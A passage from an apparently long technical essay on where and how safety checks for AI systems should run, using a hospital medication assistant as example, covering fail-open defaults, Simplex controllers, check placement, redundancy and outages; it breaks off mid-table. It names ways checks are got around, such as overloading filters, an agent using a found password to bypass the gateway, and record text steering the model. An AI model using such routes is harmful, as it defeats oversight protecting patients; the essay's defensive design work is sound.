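The customer's settings also determine whether a second filter remains. If a request specifies its own Model Armor template, the platform does not apply its built-in safety filters to that request. With project-wide settings, both Model Armor and the built-in filters can run.

OpenAI's guardrails library, which developers add to their own programs, also passes requests by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, as of February 2026, describes the default as a "fail-safe" mode, in which a check that can't run returns the same value as a check that found no violation. The name is misleading, because engineers normally call a system fail-safe if it breaks into a safe state. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, so a typo in the settings could disable a check for every request. An optional "fail-secure" mode raises an error when a check can't run.

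Databricks, a data and AI company, chose the opposite default. According to its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, updated in May 2026, the gateway blocks a request if the model that evaluates it fails, times out or gives an answer the gateway can't parse. Each check gets up to 30 seconds, in two attempts of 15, so if the evaluator never answers, the request waits that long before being blocked. Customers can set up a backup evaluator, but Databricks lists only error codes as triggers for switching to it, so a slow primary evaluator might not activate the backup. The gateway also has a Log mode for trials, which records verdicts without blocking anything, so a guardrail left in this mode by mistake gives no protection.

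AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* covers a related choice for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It describes two ways to scan an answer that is streamed piece by piece. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each piece until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately, scans in the background and blocks the rest once it finds a problem. If the model writes 40 words a second and the scan takes two seconds, a physician can see 80 unchecked words, which is enough for a complete order. The page doesn't specify what happens if the scan itself fails.

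A request can also go unchecked while every service is running. Microsoft offers a feature, still in preview, that checks the tool calls of AI agents. An agent's guardrail fully replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail doesn't check tool calls, nothing scans them.

### Why the defaults differ

Google describes its integration as built for high availability. If a check fails closed, the service stops whenever the check does, and most of the refused requests are harmless. A physician who gets no answer from the hospital assistant may also ask a public chatbot on a phone, which the hospital doesn't filter or log.

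A check that fails open can stay broken much longer than one that fails closed, because nobody has a reason to complain when drafts go through unchecked. Failing open also lets attackers get past the filter by overloading it. Databricks says it fails closed so that a brief failure of the evaluator can't bypass safety and privacy policies. A bypass matters more for agents than for chat, because an agent's action can take effect before anyone reads about it.

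A cloud provider doesn't know what a harmful answer or a refusal would cost each customer. The hospital can at least estimate both.

### A rule for choosing

Let p be the chance that an unchecked request is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful request through, and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Letting a request pass has an expected cost of pH, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Refusing is cheaper when

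pH > (1 − p)R

which rearranges to

p > R / (H + R)

Suppose a refusal delays a physician by three minutes, and the hospital considers a harmful order as bad as 5,000 such delays, or 250 hours of physicians' time. Refusing is then better when p, the probability that an unchecked order is harmful, exceeds 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. If the assistant drafts 2,000 orders a day and the dose-limit check normally stops 40 of them, p is 2%, about a hundred times the threshold. On average, passing an unchecked order would do harm equivalent to losing five hours of physicians' time, while refusing it would cause a delay of about three minutes.

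The rule treats each request separately and assumes that passing a harmless request or refusing a harmful one causes no loss. It also needs a value for p, which the hospital can estimate from the check's log on normal days, after removing false alarms and adding an allowance for the errors the check misses.

### Are requests during an outage typical?

The average for p from normal days can be badly wrong when only some requests time out. Suppose 100 in every million requests to a content filter are harmful, which is half the threshold above. The filter times out on 0.1% of harmless requests, but on 20% of harmful ones because attackers have made them long and complicated. About 1,000 harmless and 20 harmful requests then go unfiltered. Among those, p is about 2%, or 200 times the average, so passing every request that times out would let through the group most likely to be harmful.

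A complete outage affects all requests alike, so p starts near its usual value. It can still rise if attackers notice the outage, or if the same fault disables the check and corrupts the data the drafts are based on. After a major accident, patients are also sicker than usual, and more of them may need doses close to the limit.

### What if refusing is dangerous too?

When a draft is refused, the patient still needs the drug, so the physician writes the order without the assistant and may make a mistake, as staff did in the London hospital that switched to paper.

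Suppose q is the chance that an order written without the assistant contains an equally harmful error. Stopping a draft then costs the delay plus that risk, or R + qH, and refusing is cheaper only when

p − q > R / H

Both rates should count only the errors left after the physician has reviewed the order. If physicians catch nine out of ten excessive doses in the assistant's drafts, p falls from 2% to 0.2%. If the error rate in orders written without the assistant is 0.1%, the difference is still five times the threshold, so the hospital should refuse. If that rate is 0.3%, the assistant's drafts are safer even without the check. For a hospital, the difference between these error rates can matter more than the delay.

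In an emergency, a delay can do serious harm. If the assistant were the only way to order a drug and a delay were 200 times as harmful as usual, the threshold in the original rule would rise to 3.8%, so even drafts with a 2% chance of harm should pass. The hospital can avoid this situation by making sure physicians can always order drugs without the assistant.

### How much do uncertain costs matter?

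No one can be confident that a harmful order is 5,000 times as bad as a refusal, but the decision often doesn't require an exact figure. With p at 2%, refusing does less expected harm whenever H is more than 49 times R, so the hospital would be right to refuse even if it had overestimated the ratio a hundredfold.

The estimate matters more when p is small. If the true ratio could be anywhere from 500 to 50,000, the threshold is between 0.2% and 0.002%. A request with a 0.05% chance of harm falls inside this range, so the rule gives no clear answer, and the hospital needs better data or a compromise.

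Refusing requests also does more harm the longer an outage lasts. Waiting ten minutes for the assistant is a nuisance, but a ward that loses it for two days may fall behind on all its other work. The hospital should decide in advance when to switch from refusing requests to offering a limited service. Engineers who decide during the outage hear from the physicians they have locked out, but not from the patients an unchecked order might harm later.

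### Options between passing and stopping

A simpler local check can temporarily replace the full one. The hospital could store a table of absolute maximum doses on the assistant's server, so the check would work without the network or the patient-data feed. It would catch a tenfold error, but not a dose that is too high only for a patient with failing kidneys. To bring p from 2% down to the threshold of 0.02%, the table would have to catch 99% of the unsafe drafts. A check that catches 80% is much better than none, but on these figures it doesn't justify letting orders through.

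In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Before the classifier sees an action, Claude Code applies fixed rules that can forbid the action or require the user's approval, regardless of how the classifier would judge it.

A read-only service removes the most dangerous actions and keeps the rest. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a Claude Code session starts in Manual mode if auto mode is unavailable, for example because Anthropic has temporarily switched it off. The agent can then read files without asking, but needs the user's approval for most edits, commands and network access. Similarly, the hospital assistant could answer questions and summarise records without drafting orders. Reading can still do harm if the failed check is the one that protects confidential records.

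The operator can also leave some actions available and withdraw others. Claude Code has a mode in which only tools the user approved beforehand can run. The hospital could allow unchecked drafts for a short list of drugs for which even a large error does little harm, and stop drafts for blood thinners, opioids and chemotherapy. This reduces H instead of p. Someone has to draw up the list before the outage and keep it current.

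Requests that can wait can be held until the check is working again. At 2,000 drafts a day, a one-hour outage would leave about 83 orders on hold, and the dose-limit check could process them in seconds once it recovers. But a patient's condition may have changed during the hold, so the assistant should fetch the data again before the check runs. Each order also needs a deadline, after which the system returns it to the physician with a notice that no one has ordered the drug.

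### When people become the bottleneck

The hospital could also ask a pharmacist to approve each draft while the check is down. If a review takes three minutes, one pharmacist can handle 20 drafts an hour. The 83 that arrive in an average hour would need at least five pharmacists. With only two, the backlog grows by 43 an hour. After three hours, about 130 drafts are waiting, and a new one waits more than three hours for review. A surge makes this worse because it brings more orders just when pharmacists are needed elsewhere.

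Reviewers can keep up by looking less carefully, so the human check fails without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts in a coding session. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

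Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Pharmacists are also trained to find dosing errors, so the exact rates don't transfer to a hospital. The decline over a session is more relevant, because a pharmacist replacing an automatic check would also face a long series of mostly harmless cases.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggests that people pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans may also give people more to disagree with, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

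Claude Code returns to manual approval when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By Anthropic's figures, manual approval is the weaker of the two checks, though a user who knows about the blocked actions may look more closely than the testers did.

The hospital should therefore reserve its pharmacists for the few drafts that can neither wait nor go through ordinary prescribing. If these make up 5% of the total, about four arrive each hour and take 12 or 13 minutes to review. The queue also needs a limit and a default for drafts beyond it. Medication orders over the limit should go back to the physician, because approving them automatically would make the review pointless when demand is highest.

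### A guideline lookup and a medication order

Suppose a physician asks the assistant what a guideline recommends for kidney infections while the content filter is down. The filter normally finds a harmful answer in one out of 2,000 lookups. The hospital considers such an answer 100 times as bad as a refusal. This ratio is much lower than for a medication order because the physician can check the guideline and no drug is on its way to a patient. The table compares this lookup with a medication order that arrives while the dose-limit check is down.

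| | Guideline lookup | Medication order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, p | 0.05% | 2% |
| Cost of harm, H | 100 R | 5,000 R |
| Threshold, R / (H + R) | 0.99% | 0.02% |
| Expected cost of passing | 0.05 R | 100 R |
| Expected cost of refusing | 1 R | 0.98 R |
| Decision | Pass | Stop |

The lookup should pass, with a notice that the answer is unfiltered and a link to the original guideline. The order should stop, and the physician should prescribe through the ordinary order-entry system. The order should pass only if orders written in that system proved more dangerous than the assistant's unchecked drafts.

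Whether lookups should pass when the filter is down depends on how soon someone notices the failure. Passing a lookup does one-twentieth as much harm as refusing it, but this advantage disappears if the failure lasts 20 times as long because nobody complains. If a filter that blocked every lookup would be fixed within an hour, then letting lookups pass does less harm only if staff find and repair the silent failure within about 20 hours. Each unfiltered answer should therefore trigger an alarm for the engineers as well as a notice to the physician.

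## Where in the architecture should safety-critical functions sit?

The position of a safety check affects how often it fails, what else fails with it and how easily a request can get around it. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) explains why ordinary operating systems couldn't keep their data separate. These systems limited which parts of memory a user's program could reach, but the limits usually didn't apply to the operating system itself. Every part of the operating system therefore had to be correct, and nobody could confirm this because it contained more than 100,000 instructions.

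Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares each attempt to use data, a program or a device with what the user is allowed to do. It has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time, even for requests from the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The same conditions apply to the hospital's dose-limit check. The assistant's account must have no permission to edit the dose table. Order entry must refuse any draft that the check hasn't approved, so that a new feature, such as repeat prescriptions, can't skip it. The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because although comparing a dose with a maximum takes only a few lines of code, the check also fails if the dose table or the patient's weight is wrong.

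E. L. Glaser, who wrote an appendix to the Air Force study, had suggested the related principle of fail-safe defaults in 1965. Under this principle, a system allows only what someone has explicitly permitted. A mistake in the list of permissions usually locks out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

If the dose check blocks only doses above the maximum listed in its table, a drug missing from the table passes at any dose. If the check instead passes only doses below a listed maximum, it blocks every order for that drug, and a physician will probably report the problem the same day. This choice is separate from whether the check fails open or closed, because here the check is working but its rules don't cover the drug.

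### How a simple controller can guard a complex one

A reference monitor works from a list of permissions, but no list can show whether a steering command is safe, because that depends on the vehicle's speed and position. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", was designed for such cases. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

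Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but can't verify a faster one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items in a list, not to change, add or delete any. A verified check then tests in one pass whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

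With a physical machine, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex checks the command's consequences instead:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A switch predicts the state the machine would be in afterwards.
3. If a simple, trusted controller could still bring the machine back to safety from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

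The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. Suppose a rover is heading for a wall at 3 metres a second, can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and has a switch that runs every 0.1 seconds. The rover needs v²/2a = 1.5 metres to stop and can travel another 0.3 metres before the next check, so the switch has to act at least 1.8 metres from the wall. At 1 metre a second, 0.27 metres is enough. A switch set to act at half a metre would work only at the lower speed.

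The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Sha adds that engineers must verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they planned for.

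### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks to control two machines. The first was a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The network ran on Linux, while the switch and the simple controller ran on an isolated part of the same chip.

The switch combines the pendulum's two angles and two speeds into an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The simple controller takes over at 1 and hands back control at 0.1. Without this gap, control could pass back and forth many times a second. The switch also reacts if the network's output is late. The slowest of 10,000 outputs took 3.98 milliseconds, barely within the 4-millisecond cycle.

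When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the simple controller restored its balance. The switch checked only the pendulum's current state and did not predict the next one, because the chip had little spare time and the estimated region was smaller than the real one. Leaving out the prediction caused no failures in the tests, but Nesti and colleagues recommend including it because one bad command could push a machine out of the region.

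The second machine was a rover in a corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the safe side of the system limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the 100-millisecond cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, and the rover still finished the course without a collision. They acknowledge that doubling the commands may not count as a proper cyberattack.

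A larger safety margin would have made the rover less useful. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the zones at the rover's sides small to avoid many false stops. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by calculating the recoverable region for the current conditions and choosing among several trusted controllers. A more accurate region gives the complex controller more freedom. Their system stayed safe under injected faults. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing designs for backup controllers set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

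### Why language models are harder to guard

Four numbers describe the pendulum's state, but a hospital assistant's state includes the conversation, the patient's condition and every order already placed. Nobody can calculate which combinations of these are recoverable.

It can also be unclear what a safe state would be. A rover can stop, but suppose a more independent version of the assistant is replacing one blood thinner with another and has just cancelled the first. Stopping it then would leave the patient with neither drug. The hospital can prevent this by having order entry accept the cancellation and the new order only together, but someone has to anticipate each such case.

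Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that a monitor can't check a property that depends on hidden physical states, future behaviour or missing information. Whether a dose will harm a patient can depend on all three. They add that other properties take too long to check. They recommend separating a model's capability from its authority. The model may propose anything, but it may act only while the monitor can confirm that the conditions for safe operation hold. The paper sets out a research agenda, so it gives reasons for this design but doesn't measure how well it works.

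*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes tests in which small language models performed a driving task and a guardrail took over when its monitor predicted a failure. One monitor, a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard, couldn't reliably detect critical states early enough for recovery, and adding a recovery policy made little difference. A likely reason is that the training data labelled an action unsafe only if it led directly to a failure, which would teach the monitor to recognise danger only when it was too late to avoid it.

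Other recent designs check each proposed action instead of tracking a continuous state. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, a language model proposes an action as a structured record, and an independent evaluator applies a series of tests and reports the first that fails. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks the changes AI agents propose to make to cloud infrastructure. Neither design offers the guarantee of a verified Simplex system. The cloud gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

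A hospital can use reversibility as a rough substitute for a recoverable region. An unsigned draft order harms nobody, and staff can cancel a signed order until the drug leaves the pharmacy, but they can't take back a drug the patient has swallowed. If the pharmacy sends drugs out 20 minutes after the signature and cancelling takes five, a check that finishes within 15 minutes of the signature can still prevent harm.

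### Why chemical plants separate safety from control

In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system continually adjusts temperature and pressure. A separate safety system acts only when one of them passes a limit, by closing a valve or shutting down the process. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, generally requires enough separation that a fault in the control system can't disable the safety system, because the same fault could also push the process past its limit.

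Separation also keeps the safety system small. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum) presents separation as a way to simplify software-dependent systems. Engineers can then adjust the control software every week without retesting the safety software each time.

A third advantage is that a safety system's reliability target can often be more modest. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, regulators' requirements for flight-control software are usually translated as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but targets are often much less demanding for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong. No one can confirm the flight-control figure by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. If a control system causes a dangerous situation once a year and an independent safety system fails to respond one time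 in 1,000, the combination leads to an accident about once in 1,000 years, even though neither part is extraordinarily reliable.

A hospital could show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000 by running about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure, provided the tests resemble real unsafe orders. At one test order every five minutes, this would take less than 11 days.

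The main objections to separating the safety system are cost, added complexity and false trips. Two systems cost more to buy and maintain than one. Separation makes the safety system simpler but the whole machine more complicated. Nesti and colleagues found that it also required specialist knowledge and made testing harder, because they had to divide the rover's sensors and ports between the two sides.

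A false trip occurs when a safety system stops something harmless. Suppose each check misses 1% of unsafe orders and wrongly stops 1% of safe ones, and the errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Unsafe orders missed | Safe orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1% | 1% |
| Two checks, either of which can stop an order | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three checks, two of which must agree to stop an order | 0.03% | 0.03% |

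If the assistant drafts 1,960 safe orders a day, a second check would raise false stops from about 20 to 39 a day. Physicians who see that many may start looking for a way around the checks. Three checks with a majority vote would reduce both false stops and missed unsafe orders, but the hospital would have to maintain all three, and the benefit depends on the checks making errors independently.

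### How much is independence worth?

Suppose each of two checks is out of order 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out of order 0.01% of the time. A common-cause failure disables both at once. If p is the share of time each check is out of order, and β is the fraction of that time due to common causes, the share of time when both are out of order is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

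With p at 1% and β at 10%, the result is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent checks. The table shows the effect on a hospital whose assistant drafts 40 unsafe orders a day, or 14,600 a year.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Time when both checks are out of order | Unsafe drafts that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 3 |
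| 10% | 0.11% | 16 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 73 |
| All | 1% | 146 |

When a tenth of failures share a cause, adding a third check with the same weakness only reduces the number of unsafe drafts from 16 to about 15. Cutting shared causes to 1% of failures reduces the number of unsafe drafts to three without another check. The hospital would therefore gain more from moving the second check to different servers, or giving it a different source for the patient's weight, than from buying a third check.

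Outage records give a first estimate of how long two checks are down at the same time. A check that is down 1% of the time is down for 88 hours a year. Two such checks would be down together for less than an hour a year if they were independent, but for about nine and a half hours if a tenth of failures share a cause. Outage records don't include silent failures, such as a wrong weight that misleads both checks. Engineers should also list everything each check needs, including certificates, login systems and software updates, and look for items on both lists.

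Two checks can also make the same mistake while both are running. If a second language model reviews the first one's drafts, both may misread the same unusual abbreviation, especially if they were trained on similar text. A fixed dose limit is simpler, but it is more likely to fail for different reasons than the first model.

### Four positions for a safety check

A safety check can be part of the model, or it can run at the gateway that passes requests to the model, at the tool that carries out the action, or out-of-band.

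| Position | What it can check | What it depends on | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | The meaning of the whole conversation | The model's version, instructions and input | Misleading text, or a different model |
| Gateway | Every prompt and answer that passes through | The gateway, its databases and any filter service | Direct access to the model or the tool |
| Tool or actuator | The exact action and its target | Its own rules and the data they use | Another tool with the same effect, or one action split into several |
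| Out-of-band | Patterns across many requests | Complete, timely logs and someone to act on them | Harm that happens before the review |

A check inside the model consists of the model's training and instructions such as "never exceed the maximum dose". It can use information that a fixed rule would miss, such as a remark in a nurse's note that the patient may be pregnant. But it meets none of the conditions for a reference monitor, because text in the patient's record can influence it, the hospital can't test it completely, and orders that don't come from the model never go through it. An update from the supplier can also change its behaviour overnight. The check can reduce the number of bad drafts, but the hospital shouldn't rely on it to stop them all.

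The gateway is a convenient place for content filters and quotas because one installation can cover every model the hospital uses. But it checks text, which may not specify the action. If the model writes "continue as before", the gateway has no dose to check. An agent that discovers a password for the order-entry system can also bypass the gateway and call that system directly. And because every assistant in the hospital depends on the gateway, one fault there can stop them all.

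A check at the tool applies to the action, wherever the request came from. Sha gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the whole system still has to be safe. A limit in the pump protects the patient however often someone presses the button.

Such a check has to count recent doses, including those from other systems. If it only limits each order to 1,000 milligrams, four orders of 900 milligrams within an hour all pass and add up to 3,600. Even with that count, it can't determine whether the drug is the right one, because it has no access to the conversation that led to the order.

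An out-of-band check can find problems that no single request reveals, such as a rise of a fifth in a ward's doses since the last update. But it can prevent harm from an order only if it raises the alarm before the order becomes irreversible and someone is available to respond.

The tool is the best place to enforce a rule that must never be broken, provided engineers can express the rule in terms of the action. Safety functions elsewhere in the architecture can reduce the number of unsafe actions that reach the tool or find the ones its rules don't cover.

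### The hospital's dose limit, emergency stop and audit log

In the running example, the dose-limit check runs before the draft appears on the physician's screen. That saves the physician from reading unsafe drafts, but the physician can still change 5 milligrams to 50 before signing. The check therefore has to run again in order entry, on the signed order.

Running the same program twice on the same data adds little independence. As a second barrier, order entry could check doses against the simpler table of absolute maximums, which doesn't rely on the patient-data feed.

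Moving the limit into order entry means a broken check could block every order, including those physicians enter when the assistant is unavailable, and the hospital would lose its fallback. The hard limit should therefore apply only to orders the assistant drafted, while physicians get a warning they can override on orders they write themselves. This requires a reliable label for the assistant's drafts. Under fail-safe defaults, an order with no label counts as the assistant's.

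The emergency stop also belongs in order entry, where it withdraws the assistant's permission to submit drafts. An instruction to the model would work only if the model followed it, and a shutdown through the control plane might be impossible in an outage, as OpenAI's engineers found in December 2024. One option is a permission that expires after a minute unless a small, separate program renews it. Pressing the stop button or losing the connection ends the renewals.

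At 2,000 drafts a day, only one or two would normally get through before the permission expires. A fault in the renewal program would stop the assistant unnecessarily, but physicians could still prescribe without the assistant. The program also needs capacity that a surge can't use up.

The stop button doesn't cancel orders that physicians have already signed, so staff need the audit log to find them. The order-entry system should write the record of each order, because it has the final dose and the signer's name. The assistant should separately record the prompt, the retrieved data and its original draft under the same order number. The order-entry system should hold each of the assistant's orders until the order-entry record is safely stored, but analysis of the records can run out-of-band.

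Both records should go to a store outside the assistant's network that accepts new entries but doesn't let the assistant or its engineers change old ones. A monitor can compare the two sets every few minutes. If order entry has accepted an order in the assistant's name and the assistant has no record of drafting it, either an entry is missing or someone has bypassed the assistant and its checks.

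## How can safety-critical functions be kept running under stress?

Even a correctly placed dose limit does not work if its server is overloaded or it restarts without its settings. Engineers can protect against these failures in several ways, each with drawbacks.

| Protection | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | The loss of some servers overloads the rest | Servers that normally stand partly idle |
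| Isolation | A fault or surge in one workload takes down another | More systems to manage, and spare capacity that workloads can't share |
| Static stability | Running services stop when the control plane does | Outdated settings during an outage |
| Retry limits | Repeated requests keep an overload going | Some requests fail that another attempt would have saved |
| Load shedding by importance | Unimportant work crowds out urgent work | Low-ranked users may get nothing |
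| Last known good | A bad configuration stays in force | Changes arrive later, and a return to old settings can bring back old errors |
| Watchdog | A risky action continues after its safety check has failed | False stops |

### Reserved capacity and isolation

Amazon divides each region of its cloud into Availability Zones, which are some distance apart and don't share power. According to the Amazon Builders' Library article *Static stability using Availability Zones*, a service that Amazon runs in three zones has 50% more capacity than it needs, so any two zones can carry the whole load. A service spread evenly over n zones needs extra capacity of 1/(n − 1) to survive the loss of one, which is 100% with two zones, 50% with three and 20% with six.

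A hospital that needs one server like the $400,000 machine in Brussels would pay $800,000 for two. Three half-size servers would give the same protection for $600,000 if each cost half as much. For comparison, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000.

Starting replacement servers only after a failure is cheaper, but AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that this works less well in a large failure, because it relies on the control plane and on free capacity elsewhere. Other affected customers will be looking for the same capacity.

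Spare zones help only if the customer's software can run without the failed zone. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that overheating in a single data centre in 2026 affected one of six zones in Northern Virginia, yet the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had problems with its core functions for more than five hours. Spare capacity also covers only one emergency at a time. A 50% surge in demand uses up all the spare capacity of a three-zone service, so losing a zone during the surge would overload the other two.

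Isolation limits how far a fault can spread. Suppose one of three zones has a software bug that health checks don't detect. If every component may forward a request to any zone, a request that passes through five components has only a (2/3)⁵, or 13%, chance of avoiding the faulty zone. If components forward requests only within their own zone, the chance is 67%. Amazon builds its most basic services this way and accepts the extra work of managing a separate copy in each zone. It supports the design with this calculation and its own experience but reports no measured comparison.

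### Static stability

A statically stable system keeps working when something it depends on fails, using the state it already has. In Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, each physical machine stores the information it needs to route network traffic. If the control plane fails, the machine may not receive updates about new servers or security rules, but existing traffic continues.

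Recovery should also need as few changes as possible, as AWS advises. A standby server that is already running only has to receive traffic, whereas a new one first needs a machine, settings and credentials, and any of the systems that supply them may be down too.

For the hospital, static stability means the dose-limit server keeps its dose table, cached permissions and certificates on its own disk, so it can even restart without the control plane. Corrections can't reach the server during an outage, so the hospital also needs a maximum age for the table and a way to deliver an urgent correction by hand.

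Upgrades and restarts are risky because a machine may discard its old state and then fail to fetch a new copy. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 30 September in which some upgraded network gateways couldn't retrieve the configuration they needed from the control plane.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 severely tested Amazon's own design. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that automatically manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

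Three independent copies of a program update DynamoDB's address records. One copy fell far behind and wrote an old set of records over a newer one. It had checked that its set was the newest only before it started, and that check was out of date by the time it wrote the records. A second copy then deleted the old set during a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB without any address. Amazon runs three copies so that updates can continue if one fails, but running several also made this collision possible.

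| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB becomes unreachable |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the DNS records, but new servers still can't start |
| 5:28 am | Some new servers start, many without working network connections |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects that health checks are failing on healthy machines |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off the automatic response to those checks |
| 1:50 pm | New servers start normally |
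| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

Servers that customers had started before the outage ran normally throughout, as designed. New ones couldn't start, and many customers couldn't sign in to the management console until 1:25 am. The original fault was repaired after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, so more than four-fifths of it came after the repair.

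Much of the delay came from expired leases. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and can start new servers only on machines whose lease is current. To keep leases current, it has to check each machine every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, since the overload continued after its trigger was gone.

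Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines at 4:14 am. The leases were back by 5:28 am, but the software that sends network settings to new servers then had a large backlog of its own.

Some running services failed because their credentials expired. Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, replaces machines whose credentials have expired, but it couldn't start the replacements during the outage, which blocked the affected clusters. Engineers didn't restore the last of them until 4:05 am on 21 October. A statically stable service therefore needs credentials that last through the longest outage and recovery it has to survive.

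### Limits on retries

Google's *Handling Overload* describes two limits on retries. A client tries each request at most three times, and it stops retrying once retries reach 10% of its requests. The second limit cuts the worst-case load from almost three times the normal number of requests to about 1.1 times.

In the earlier example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, the second limit raises the safe load from 333 new requests a second to about 909. At 700 new requests a second, the server receives at most 770 attempts a second, which leaves capacity to clear at least 230 queued requests a second. A backlog of 2,000 requests therefore clears in about nine seconds. Without the limit, the backlog kept growing.

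Google also allows retries only in the layer directly above the one that refused the request. With these limits, a request can fail because the client has used up its retries, even though another server had room. Netflix reduces this problem by withdrawing retries from unimportant requests first, according to Mendiratta and Fedorka in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*.

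### Load shedding by importance

Google gives every request one of four levels of criticality:

- CRITICAL_PLUS, for requests whose failure would seriously affect users
- CRITICAL, the default for live services, whose failure users would also notice
- SHEDDABLE_PLUS, the default for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later
- SHEDDABLE, for work that can often be partly unavailable and sometimes entirely so

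When a customer exceeds its quota, a server refuses requests at one criticality level only if it is already refusing all requests at lower levels. An overloaded server also refuses less critical requests first. Requests triggered by another request inherit its level by default, so a server deep inside the system can identify important work. A request's criticality is separate from how quickly it needs a response. For example, search suggestions must appear while the user is typing, but Google can drop them without much harm.

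The chapter comes from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*. Google has since completely rewritten the book, so the company's current practice may differ. Google reports that four levels are enough for almost every service but doesn't measure how much the scheme helps.

Half of Netflix's playback requests are early fetches, which devices send in case the viewer presses play. Viewers hardly notice if these fail. In tests Netflix published, engineers overloaded a server that treated all requests alike, and early fetches and real plays failed at the same rate. When the server prioritized real plays, all of them succeeded in the test, while many early fetches failed.

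Prioritizing requests can't prevent failures, however, when the important ones alone exceed capacity. This happened at Netflix during a popular live event, and some important requests failed. *Techniques to weather demand shifts* (SREcon, 2025), a slide deck by Netflix engineers, reports that tuning shortened recovery after a tenfold surge from 8–15 minutes to 3–4. These are the company's own figures, and the tuning involved more than priorities.

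### The hospital at twice its capacity

Suppose the hospital's servers can do 100 units of work a minute, and 200 units a minute arrive after a major accident. Drafting an order takes six units, and each draft needs two dose checks of one unit each, one before the physician signs and one after. The table shows the first minute of the surge, when some of the checks are for orders drafted earlier.

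| Function | Google's level | Requests | Work needed | Served without priorities | Served with priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose checks | CRITICAL_PLUS | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
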